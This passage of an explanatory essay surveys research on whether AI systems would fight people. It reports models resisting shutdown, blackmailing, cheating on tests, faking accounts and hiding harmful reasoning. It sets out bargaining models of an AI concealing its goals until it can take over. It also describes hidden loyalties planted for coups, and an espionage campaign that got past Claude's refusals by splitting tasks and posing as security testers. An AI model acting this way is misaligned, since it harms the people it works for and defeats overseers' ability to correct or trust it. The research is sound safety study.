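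The prompt made staying active the agents' main motivation and added either a selfish or a shared energy goal. Agents seldom chose direct sabotage, even in a version that made it easy, although those with the selfish goal sometimes gave one another self-serving advice. Some agents with the shared goal shut themselves down by donating energy to revive others. An assigned goal could therefore override an explicit instruction to survive, which would be surprising if these models had learned a strong survival drive. But the models had 9 billion parameters or fewer, and larger ones may behave differently.

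Threats of shutdown also affect models differently. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), some agents became more likely to copy themselves, despite explicit resource limits, when told that failure would lead to their shutdown, while the Claude models remained stable. *Survive at All Costs* gave 20 models 1,000 choices between accepting shutdown and harming others to avoid it. It asked each model for one thought to show users and another to keep hidden. The share of harmful choices in the hidden thoughts ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, which refused to choose in about 68% of cases, to 92.7% for GPT-5-Chat.

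GPT-5-Chat chose harm in only 0.9% of the thoughts meant for users to see. This could be evidence of concealment, or the model could have been imitating fiction, since asking an AI facing shutdown for a secret thought resembles a scene from a thriller. The researchers acknowledge that there is no agreed way to reveal a model's real thoughts.

Training can also change what a model treats as a threat. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, studied threats used for extortion. In their example, Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. The researchers wanted Bob's AI agent to respond the same way if Alice threatened to burn the $100 instead, because burning it would hurt only Alice.

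They tested this in 101 scenarios. Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, made GPT-3.5's responses to the two kinds of threat much more alike than describing the idea in a prompt did, though it sometimes had strong side effects. So developers can attach a threat response to something that nobody had any reason to protect. The scenarios also included pointless threats, which were threats to do something that mattered to neither Bob nor his agent. These are a valuable control for any test of fear in AI, because a model that gives in to one is reacting to the form of a threat and has nothing at stake.

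### Patterns that work like emotions

Anthropic looked inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for machinery that corresponds to emotions such as fear and anger, because behaviour alone can't show whether a model has it. Its researchers had the model write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, fed the stories back through the model, and recorded the pattern of internal activity that went with each emotion. They then checked the patterns on new text. In messages where a user reported taking the painkiller Tylenol, increasing only the dose strengthened the pattern for "afraid" and weakened the one for "calm".

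To find out whether the patterns affected behaviour, the researchers artificially strengthened or weakened them, a technique called steering. They used an early, unreleased version of the model in scenarios like the blackmail test described earlier. Without steering, it used blackmail 22% of the time. Strengthening "desperate" increased the rate and strengthening "calm" reduced it. The same two patterns affected how often the model cheated on programming tasks that it couldn't complete honestly. In some cases, the "desperate" pattern led to more cheating even though the model's written reasoning showed no sign of pressure.

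This is strong evidence that representations learned largely from human writing can push a model towards hostile acts, but they don't closely match fight-or-flight. In the Tylenol example, the danger was to the user. The "desperate" pattern also rose when the model kept failing programming tests or was using up its token budget, so it seems to track pressure in general, not only threats to the model. Weakening "nervous" made blackmail more common, which suggests that a pattern close to fear was making the model less likely to blackmail. Moderate "anger" also increased blackmail, but strong anger led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company and so lose its leverage.

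Anthropic found that the patterns mostly track whichever emotion matters for the text at hand, including that of a character in a story, rather than a lasting mood. The model could still have a standing disposition, just as a rat that isn't afraid all day is always ready to become afraid. The weights that produce the "desperate" pattern are present in every conversation.

*Survive at All Costs* used steering to strengthen or suppress a pattern linked to self-preservation in three small open models. Strengthening it made harmful choices more common, and suppressing it made them less common. This comes closer to the earlier suggestion of suppressing the activity behind a defensive response. The results show that the pattern influences the models' choices, but strong steering can also affect a model's general performance, so the change may not be specific to self-defence.

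### Whether stories about hostile AI are to blame

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic offered an explanation of why Claude 4 models had resorted to blackmail in tests. They considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but came to think that a gap in safety training was largely responsible. That training had consisted mostly of conversations without tools, so it had taught the model little about how to behave when it could act on its own. In such situations, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as pretraining had taught it to expect an AI to act.

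Two of their results support this. In a related test where Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research, it misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In the formula above, a different name would reduce the weight of the trained character. Further training on stories about well-behaved AI made misconduct less common, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. Much of the drop from 65% to 19% mentioned earlier came from combining such stories with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow.

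Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the model learned its expectations from science fiction, but their experiments don't establish that, because good stories might improve a model even if it had learned its bad behaviour elsewhere. Testing the cause would require changing the text the model originally learned from.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on a version with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. The researchers then tested the models on thousands of questions about what an AI assistant would do in a given situation, each with one acceptable and one harmful answer. The questions were divided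 into two sets, and the synthetic documents covered situations from only the first.

| Training text | Harmful answers, first set | Harmful answers, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary writing about AI therefore made these models worse, though nobody intended it to. This counts somewhat against the weak reading of premise 4, which says that nothing gives AI hostile or defensive motives by default. But a model that answered at random would choose the harmful option 50% of the time, so a score of 45% is weak evidence of any inclination to harm. The filter also removed neutral discussion of AI as well as hostile stories, so the comparison can't show that the hostile stories in particular made the models worse.

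Adding text about badly behaved AI had a small effect that didn't extend to the second set of questions. After post-training, that model gave fewer harmful answers than the one trained on ordinary text, though Tice and colleagues report that other ways of adding such text had a lasting bad effect. Adding good examples had a much larger and lasting effect. After post-training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them gave harmful answers 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary one. A shortage of good examples may therefore matter more than a surplus of bad ones. All these results come from small models answering multiple-choice questions, which is very different from agents choosing what to do.

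### Whether role-play can be a motive

A sceptic can accept all of this and still say that the model is only playing a part. The Next Web (2026) replies that this makes no difference to the executive who receives the blackmail letter, because a perfect imitation of self-preservation does the same damage. That is right about the harm, but whose conflict it is depends partly on who supplied the motive. The user supplies it by writing a story in which an AI must kill to survive and connecting the model to real equipment, but no human supplies it when a routine email about a software replacement is enough to bring out the same character.

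The question becomes urgent when models can use tools. In one experiment in *Survive at All Costs*, four models kept the accounts of a simulated company after the researchers told them that consecutive losses would lead to their dismissal. All four reported the results correctly in two profitable years. By the third year of losses, three invented a profit in 4 out of 5 runs, and the fourth did so in 2 out of 5. They often also overwrote the original data, which would have destroyed records at a real company. However, the profitable years gave the models no bad news to hide, so they may have faked profits to please the board rather than to save themselves.

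An actor who plays a murderer stops when the play ends. If the model played the same part in every setting, the part would count as a motive of its own, which here means a disposition that lasts across situations. The role-play objection is therefore strongest where the behaviour disappears when the setting changes. The fifth mark of fight-or-flight also tests whether this happens.

### How the evidence fits the five marks

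| Mark | Evidence from imitation |
|---|---|
| Own stake | Weak. Some agents attacked without an assigned goal, but the rules told them that they could die. |
| Detects threats | Partial. Internal patterns track danger, though not specifically danger to the model. |
| Attack or escape | Clear in some models and absent in others. |
| Priority | Mixed. Some models abandoned a task to avoid poison and others walked into it. |
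| Persistence | Weak so far. |

The best evidence on persistence comes from *Survive at All Costs*, which gave three small models the same choices again but asked for one answer instead of a public thought and a hidden one. Harmful choices fell from 45.9% to 4.1% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 25.8% to 8.2% for Qwen3-8B, and from 14.0% to 6.3% for a small DeepSeek model. Most of the apparent willingness to harm therefore depended on the request for a hidden thought. GPT-4o's response to the word "game" and Claude's response to a change of name are further evidence that a prompt's wording affects behavior. Gemini 2.5 Pro is an exception because it attacked in half of its trials under both prompts, but this evidence is weak because there were only six trials per prompt.

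Sensitivity to wording also makes a low score less reassuring. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on scenarios similar to the test, yet it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such scenarios. Training on examples in which the AI advised a user facing an ethical dilemma generalized better, although the AI itself was under no threat in them. A developer who trains only on known scenarios can therefore lower the test score and still have a model that behaves badly in situations the test doesn't cover.

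## Whether AI systems with goals of their own would come into conflict with people

If premise 4 is false, some AI systems have goals that nobody assigned to them, but they might still never fight anyone. Companies, neighbours and countries often want incompatible things, and they mostly settle because fighting uses up part of what they are fighting over. Political scientists have identified conditions under which settlements fail, and these may be more common between humans and AI than between two groups of humans.

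### Why rivals usually settle

The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, argued that under very broad conditions, rational states have a settlement available that both would prefer to war. His bargaining model can be applied to an AI and humans disputing a prize worth 1. Suppose the AI would win a war and take everything with probability p, and that by fighting the AI would lose a and humans would lose b, measured as shares of the prize. War is then worth an average of p − a to the AI and 1 − p − b to humans, so both would prefer any split that gives the AI between p − a and p + b. If p is 0.3 and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, the AI should accept anything above 0.2, and humans should be willing to give up anything below 0.4.

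The model also shows why good behaviour from a weak AI proves little about its goals. If the AI has a 1% chance of winning and fighting would do it harm equal to 5% of what is at stake, it would expect to lose more than it gained by fighting, so it should give in to any demand whatever its goals are. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* adds that such an AI would have reason to hide its goals until it was strong enough to pursue them.

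Fearon found two main reasons why rational sides can end up at war. They may have private information about their strength and a reason to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argues that both problems would be unusually severe between humans and AI. He limits the argument to AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can plan around other people's decisions, and have roughly human-level power. These systems wouldn't need a government, since loosely coordinated ones could still fight something like a civil war. Goldstein leaves out vastly stronger systems because they would have little reason to bargain with people.

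### Disagreeing about who would win

Suppose the AI puts its chance of winning at 99%, while humans think it is 50%. The AI will demand at least 0.99 − a, and humans will concede at most 0.5 + b. A settlement exists only if

0.99 − a ≤ 0.5 + b, or a + b ≥ 0.49

The two sides' combined losses from war therefore have to reach 49% of everything at stake before a deal is possible. If each side expects to lose 0.2, the AI demands at least 0.79, humans offer no more than 0.70, and they fight. If each expects to lose 0.25, the AI demands at least 0.74 and humans can offer up to 0.75, so a deal is just possible. This holds whichever side has the odds right. If they agreed on the odds, even a tiny expected loss would leave room for a deal.

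The 49% figure depends on how one counts the costs. In Goldstein's version of the model, war destroys a fraction d of the prize and the winner takes the rest, so a side that expects to lose also expects to bear less of the destruction. With the same two estimates, a deal requires 0.99(1 − d) + 0.5(1 − d) ≤ 1, so war would have to destroy at least about a third of the prize.

Goldstein gives several reasons to expect humans and AI to disagree about who would win a war between them. Test scores are a poor guide to the outcome, there has never been such a war to learn from, and some human weapons, such as poison gas, might not harm a machine. He concedes that the two sides could find a war hard to predict and still agree on the odds. But he thinks they may draw different conclusions from the same evidence, and that people who regard AI as a docile tool may put their own chance of victory at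 100%. Uncertainty about AI's abilities also makes bluffing more effective.

Human armies may soon have a similar problem with each other. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, said in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in October 2025 that countries can count each other's ships and tanks but have no good way to compare their software without fighting.

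None of this makes war the likely outcome. Humans have always misjudged each other's strength, yet most countries are at peace most of the time. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Goldstein's reasons support a higher risk of war, but not any particular estimate of it.

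### When one side is growing stronger

The second problem can cause a war even if both sides agree about everything. Suppose humans and an AI divide a prize worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. If they fight this year, the winner takes both prizes. The AI's chance of winning is 0.3 now but will be higher next year, and a war in either year reduces each side's payoff by 0.1.

If humans fight now, they can expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3. If they wait, they can get at most the whole prize this year. Next year, the AI will demand at least its new chance of winning minus 0.1, leaving humans the rest.

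| AI's chance of winning next year | Most that humans can get by waiting | What humans can expect from fighting now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

In the last row, humans do better to attack now even if the AI gives up everything this year. Both sides could avoid war if the AI promised to take only 0.6 next year. Humans would then get 1.4 in total, and the AI's 0.6 would be more than the 0.5 it could expect from a war now. But next year the AI will be able to get at least 0.8 by fighting, so it will have a reason to break the promise, and humans know that. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Powell (2006) suggests that such problems can explain wars that a lack of information can't.

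Goldstein expects AI to create commitment problems because its abilities grow steadily with more data and computing power, sometimes jump without warning, and might grow much faster once AI systems improve themselves. Sudden jumps are the most dangerous. If power shifts gradually, the sides can adjust their deal in small steps, but no concession made now can make up for a large enough jump later. His historical examples include Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, meant to stop Iraq from getting the bomb.

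Some deals also shift the balance of power. In every later negotiation, an AI is weaker if it has agreed to have an off switch, and humans are weaker if they have agreed to let the AI improve itself. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because allowing even a little would shift power a little.

Today, an early strike against an AI usually means retraining it or withdrawing it from service, which is cheap for the developer and hardly counts as war. The danger increases when an AI is strong enough to resist but people still think they can stop it. An AI that expects people to act against it may also strike first. As with resisting shutdown, even a small chance of success can be worth taking if the AI has little to lose by trying.

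States face the same problem with each other. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that this competition creates a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state develops superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. All parties to that war would be human, as the wielder thesis predicts, although they would be fighting over AI rather than using it as a weapon.

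### Goldstein's proposals for keeping the peace

Even a war that has started can stay limited. Goldstein illustrates this with a game in which each side chooses between limited and total war. Each gets 0.4 if both choose limited war and 0.1 if both choose total war. If only one side chooses limited war, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. If q is the chance that the other side chooses limited war, then limited war is worth 0.4q and total war is worth 0.3q + 0.1(1 − q). Limited war is the better choice only if q is above one half, so each side has to think that the other will probably choose it too.

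Human enemies often limit their wars by relying on obvious dividing lines, such as a river, a border, or the difference between soldiers and civilians. The lines hold partly because each side has something similar to lose. An AI might have no civilians or cities of its own, and its data centres might be inside human cities. Goldstein worries that a war with AI would therefore be harder to limit.

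He proposes several remedies:

- better measurement of AI abilities, to reduce disagreement about who would win
- a cap on how fast those abilities grow
- a territory for AI systems, perhaps in Antarctica, with a border that both sides could recognise
- property and contract rights, so that AI systems would lose by disrupting trade
- citizenship for AI systems in existing democracies, or a democratic state of their own, because democracies rarely fight each other

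Better measurement looks useful whatever the merits of the other proposals. The cap is harder to defend as a peace proposal, because Goldstein lists self-improvement among the things humans and AI would fight over. It might work if people imposed it before any AI was strong enough to resist. Territory and property would give AI systems more to lose but also more power, which could worsen the commitment problem the cap is supposed to solve.

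### Whether AI would rather avoid people or trade with them

A more hopeful argument is that, in nature, powerful creatures with different aims mostly leave each other alone. Humans could probably wipe out jellyfish, but it is easier to swim somewhere else. People ignore plankton, and they protect bees because bees pollinate crops. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away. Greater ability would make it easier for an AI to destroy people, but also to avoid them or cooperate with them, so ability alone doesn't show which it would choose.

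Peaceful coexistence between species in nature is only weak reassurance, because most pairs of species don't need the same things. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests invasive species as a better comparison, because developers build AI to do the work that humans do now. An invasive species often displaces a native one when it fills the same role better. Indifference can also kill, and people have killed many rainforest plants and animals without any hostility toward them.

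A second argument holds that an AI would gain more from trade than from theft. An AI that wanted only to own as many paperclips as possible, and was about as capable as a person, would have little to gain from crime, because its operators would switch it off if they caught it. If the law let it own property, it could earn money and buy paperclips. A more capable AI could become very rich in the same way, and would have less reason to attack people as they became less of a threat. It might even defend property law, which would protect what it owned once newer models made it obsolete.

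The argument works best for crimes that someone is likely to detect. Suppose an AI with property worth 100 finds a secret way to double it at other people's expense. If it has a 40% chance of getting caught and losing everything, it ends up with 0.6 × 200 = 120 on average, so the crime is profitable. Once the chance of getting caught passes 50%, the AI loses on average. Fearon's model is of little help here because an offer to refrain in return for money would be extortion, and anyone who paid would invite another demand.

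A larger objection is that deals depend on a balance of power. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that a useful AI too weak to defeat us might well make a mutually beneficial deal, but would probably keep it only until it could take over. Two countries with nuclear weapons can have a stable peace because each could destroy the other. If one found a reliable way to win, the other would have little left to bargain with.

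The bargaining model supports this, though it predicts a peace that is bad for people rather than a war. If the AI has a 99% chance of winning and would lose the equivalent of 1% of the prize by fighting, it will demand at least 98% of the prize, and humans will do better to accept than to fight. In an economy 100 times larger than today's, the remaining 2% would still be twice the size of today's entire economy. But the AI could demand more the following year, and people would have no way to refuse. The wielder thesis is about conflict, so it could still be true even if humans peacefully lost almost everything.

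### Wars that start too fast to stop

Scharre describes a kind of conflict that, unlike those discussed so far, doesn't require an AI with goals. Since at least the 1980s, some warships and missile batteries have had an automatic mode that shoots down incoming missiles when there is no time for a person to decide. Scharre expects this kind of machine control to spread over several decades until thousands of drones on each side react to one another along a whole front, with people watching like coaches on the sidelines. Armies that would prefer to keep humans in control may give up that control because a faster enemy would otherwise beat them.

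He compares the danger to a flash crash, in which trading programs react to each other and prices collapse before anyone understands why. A "flash war" would escalate the same way. As an invented example, suppose two automated systems each answer the other's last attack with one that is 10% stronger. After 50 attacks, they are about 117 times as strong as at the start. At a tenth of a second per attack, this takes five seconds. If a person spends ten minutes reviewing each attack before it is launched, it takes more than eight hours, which gives people time to intervene.

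Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too sharply. Wars have no such mechanism, but human hesitation has sometimes served as one. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, was supposed to report the attack to his superiors, but he reasoned that a real one would involve far more missiles and correctly concluded that the system was wrong.

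In a flash war, people would set the aims and machines would choose the individual strikes, too fast for anyone to intervene. The wielder thesis would be right about who was fighting, since the war would be between two states. But Zador and LeCun's assurance that the robots will remain under our command would be false, even though no machine had a motive of its own.

### Language models in simulated crises

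Researchers have begun to test how language models handle such crises. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced their intentions and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

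| Model | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The levels are cumulative, so the first column may include some games in which a model threatened a strategic strike without using a tactical weapon. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and only once. In both of GPT-5.2's cases, the model chose a lower level and the simulation raised it at random to imitate an accident.

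No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time after a nuclear threat or attack. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in 17% of games without a deadline and in all games with one.

Some of these results bear on the bargaining model. When an accident made a move more aggressive, the other side couldn't tell that the escalation was unintended, which is how a flash war might begin. In every game about a rising and a declining power, Payne found models reasoning that they should act before the balance shifted. This is weaker evidence of a commitment problem than it sounds, because the model playing the rising power had read in the scenario that the opportunity might not come again. Every game also ended with a winner, which may have made any concession look like a defeat.

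Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much more restraint than Payne did when they asked models for advice on single decisions. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, varied the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. None recommended actual use more than 2% of the time. The difference from Payne's results may be due to the format, since these models had no opponent who could respond and no game to lose. The two studies also used mostly different models.

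The advice was unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis prompts. For 24% of those prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A government that asked only once would not see this variation.

The models' choices also depended on which country they were advising. They chose a nuclear option 31% of the time for North Korea and 10% of the time for the United States. This suggests they were predicting what a particular state would do, rather than acting on a fixed tendency toward aggression. Payne's models were also playing assigned leaders, one of whom the instructions described as unpredictable. Both studies are therefore better evidence about the risks of using AI as an adviser or commander than about what AI systems would fight for themselves. To study the latter,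 researchers would have to let models bargain on their own behalf, for example over whether a developer may replace them, and see whether they accept a reasonable deal.

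## People who use AI against other people

Governments, criminals and terrorists already have motives for attacking people, so they can use AI to do it even if the AI has no motives. This is the central point of Michael Huemer's 2025 paper in *AI and Society*. He argues that an AI is unlikely to have hostile goals of its own, that attack takes fewer resources than defence, and that terrorists and governments are the likely users.

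### Huemer's three claims

The first claim may be true of any single system but not of all systems together. If one agent run in a million turned hostile, a company with ten million runs a year could expect ten attacks a year. Hardly anyone joins a terrorist group either, yet Huemer takes the threat from those few seriously, so he would have to show that hostile machines will be much rarer than terrorists or much less capable.

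In a Noema essay, Blake Richards and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They consider mass death from misuse a real possibility and extinction by a rogue superintelligence unlikely, partly because such a system would need people to supply its energy and chips. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reply that a system far better than people at planning and persuasion could probably get resources without willing help, for example by trading in financial markets or impersonating someone. Because both sides are discussing a superintelligence, their disagreement has little bearing on an agent that breaks into one company.

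Attack can be easier than defence because an attacker needs only one gap, so a defender has to close them all. If a network has 100 possible entry points and each has an independent 1% chance of being open, the chance that at least one is open is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Halving each entry point's chance of being open only reduces this to about 39%. In biology and chemistry, the same knowledge can help attackers or defenders. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 demonstration in which an AI system built to design medicines generated thousands of potential chemical weapons, though designing a molecule on a computer is much easier than making it. The Center on Long-Term Risk singles out bioweapons and cyberattacks as near-term dangers because AI lowers the barriers to both.

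However, if an AI agent had a motive of its own, it would benefit from the same easy attacks and open entry points as a terrorist. Huemer's second claim is therefore a reason to expect more conflict, but it doesn't show who will start it. His conclusion about the likely users depends heavily on his first claim.

AI would also help terrorists and governments in different ways. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 groups want to kill a great many people but only one of them (0.1%) is competent enough to try. If AI raised the competent share to 5%, there would be 50 such groups, even though none had become more hostile. Most governments can already kill on a large scale, so AI would add less to that ability and perhaps more to their speed, surveillance and independence from their own soldiers.

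### Nielsen's argument about power

In *ASI existential risk* (2025), the scientist Michael Nielsen argues that people pay too much attention to whether AI will go rogue. He imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking a superintelligence to design a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. In his view, an AI that understands nature deeply enough to discover very useful things will also discover closely related dangerous ones. Nielsen calls a cheap, easily made technology that could kill most of humanity a "recipe for ruin". Nobody knows whether one exists, but if it does, an AI that speeds up science might find it centuries sooner than people would have. He thinks the danger comes from the power AI provides, whether people or the AI itself use it.

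Nielsen's example of people who would want such a recipe is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s. Some of its leaders moved from predicting the apocalypse to trying to cause it. The cult had scientists, money and large programmes for chemical and biological weapons, but its attacks killed only dozens of people, which is some evidence that the practical work is hard. Nielsen worries that a capable AI would do that work for such a group.

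Developers can train a model to refuse such requests, but Nielsen doesn't expect this safeguard to keep working. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars' worth of further training made an openly available model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents. Armies and intelligence services will also want models without the restrictions. Nielsen also thinks that work on making models well behaved can increase the danger, because it makes them easier to sell. Training on human feedback helped make ChatGPT polite enough for a mass market, and its success helped set off a race between companies.

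Nielsen rejects the summary that he is worried about misuse rather than rogue AI. His argument gives reasons to fear human users, but no reason to think that they will drive every conflict involving AI. It also weakens the reassurance that people sometimes take from the idea that users drive these conflicts, because a perfectly obedient AI could still help someone end civilisation. He admits that his case rests partly on toy models.

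He goes too far, though, in treating the question of control as secondary. Some precautions work whoever the attacker is. Companies that make DNA to order, for example, can stop a terrorist or an AI agent by screening requests for dangerous sequences. But other precautions only work against one kind of attacker. Checking the identities of an AI company's customers doesn't stop an agent that attacks outsiders during the company's own tests, and training that agent to stay within its task doesn't stop a terrorist who uses a different model.

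### An espionage campaign run mostly by AI

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) documents a case of people using an AI agent to spy on organisations. The company detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a group that it calls GTG-1002 and describes as sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful.

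The operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They built software that split each attack into small technical tasks and passed these to separate copies of Claude, so that each task looked legitimate by itself. They also told Claude they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing a client's defences. The times in the table come from two examples Anthropic gives.

| Stage | What Claude did | What people did |
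|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Very little | Named the organisation |
| Finding a way in | Scanned systems, found a weakness, and wrote and tested code to exploit it (1–4 hours) | Reviewed the findings and approved the break-in (2–10 minutes) |
| Moving through the network | Collected passwords and other credentials and tested where they worked | Approved their use and access to the most sensitive systems |
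| Taking data | Searched databases, copied account details and sorted them by value (2–6 hours) | Approved what to take out (5–20 minutes) |

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In the two timed examples, people contributed between 1% and 14% of the working time. But the amount of work each did is a poor guide to who drove the conflict. A judge may take a minute to sign a search warrant that the police spend a day carrying out, but the judge still decided that there would be a search.

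The human operators set the operation's aim, and they chose hostile means when they approved each break-in, although Claude selected the techniques. They could have stopped the operation at any approval point. Anthropic could also stop it, and it banned the accounts as it identified them over ten days. Claude might have refused if it had not been deceived. Criminal lawyers would call Claude an innocent agent, like a nurse who injects a patient with poison because a murderer has told her the syringe contains medicine. Claude resembles that nurse more than a hired killer, who knows what he is doing.

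The operators had less control than the approvals suggest. In the database example, Claude had already copied password data and created a hidden account for later access before an operator reviewed anything. Claude also often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have credentials that didn't work. The operators had to check its results, which slowed them down.

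Anthropic could see only what happened through its own product, and it did not publish the victims' names or technical traces that outsiders could use to check its account. If the account is accurate, the campaign is strong evidence that people will use AI agents to act on their own motives. It does not show whether agents also have motives, because Claude could have done its part without any.

Later cases involve a wider range of people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CyberScoop, these included a Russian-aligned spying campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates who built tools to exploit software weaknesses. CyberScoop also reports Anthropic's conclusion that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals.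 That fits Huemer's concern about small groups, at least for cyberattacks.

### AI in current wars

Armies use AI to find targets and to hit them. In April 2024, +972 Magazine reported that an Israeli system called Lavender had at one point marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine that they knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time and that they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The Israeli military disputed this account. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts had to verify each target independently.

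If the officers were right, reviewing all 37,000 names would have taken about 206 hours, and around 3,700 people would have been marked by mistake. Commanders set the aim and chose to bomb. They could have stopped any strike, but 20 seconds is hardly enough to find an error, so a machine's mistake could determine who died. "Humans" is therefore a weak answer to the third question in practice, though this doesn't make the machine a party to the war.

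In Ukraine, radio jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its operator, so some drones steer themselves over the last stretch once the operator has picked a target. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, wrote in 2025 that this autonomy could raise the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. The operator decides what to attack and how, but can't call the drone back in its final seconds, just as a soldier can't call back a grenade after throwing it.

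People have also tried to use commercial language models to develop weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that Anthropic shut down attempts to use Claude for purposes including weapons software and state surveillance, in cases with ties to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen. People chose the aims in these cases too, but the weapons cases involve preparing weapons and provide little evidence about who controls them in battle.

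### A coup with fewer accomplices

Someone who wants to seize power illegally usually needs many people to obey. In Moscow in August 1991, elite units did not carry out the coup plotters' plan to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025) that advanced AI could remove this need by doing the work of soldiers, officials and engineers.

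AI could make a coup easier by reducing the number of people who must cooperate. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a coup needs 50 key people and each has a 95% chance of going along with it. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them comply is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If AI reduces the number to 5, the chance rises to about 77%. In practice, officers watch each other and tend to defect or obey together, so the gap would probably be smaller.

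Davidson and colleagues identify three dangers. Leaders could openly build AI systems loyal to them personally instead of to the law. Someone inside a developer or a government could plant a loyalty that stays hidden until the system is in wide use. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or hacking. The remedies include firm rules about what AI systems may do for their owners, independent inspections for hidden loyalties, and access to the strongest systems for more than one group.

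In an open seizure of power using AI, the leader sets the aim and gives the hostile orders. The leader no longer needs the soldiers and officials who could have stopped it by refusing, because AI can do their work. An AI trained to refuse such orders could partly replace that check, so in this case an AI that does not always obey would be safer.

Conflicts caused by AI systems with a secret loyalty are harder to classify. Such a conflict would be attributable to the person who planted the loyalty, but the systems would appear to ordinary users to have a motive of their own, since they would persistently pursue something those users had not assigned. Investigators who looked only at behaviour could mistake a coup for a rebellion by machines, and the plotter would have good reason to encourage the mistake. The systems might also go on protecting the plotter's regime after his death. Their aim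 would still have come from a person, but no living person would be directing them.

No one has yet carried out such a coup. The scenario shows that people using AI could cause some of the worst possible outcomes, but not how likely those outcomes are.

### What the counts can show

Counts of past incidents may not settle who causes most of the harm, because the results depend heavily on what the counters set out to collect. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, summarises Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The most common use was making attack tools such as malware, which about 560 of the accounts (67.3%) did.

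All 832 accounts involve human misuse because Anthropic chose them for that reason. An agent that attacked someone without orders might not get an account banned, so the data can't show how common such attacks are. The data also cover misuse only by people Anthropic caught. Its reports of individual operations are even more selective. In a news story carried by WDBO, the company says that its latest cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it found.

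The AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) classifies risks by cause and intent. Its first version, which Peter Slattery and colleagues published in 2024, contained 777 risks from 43 documents.

| Who or what causes the risk | Share | Intent | Share |
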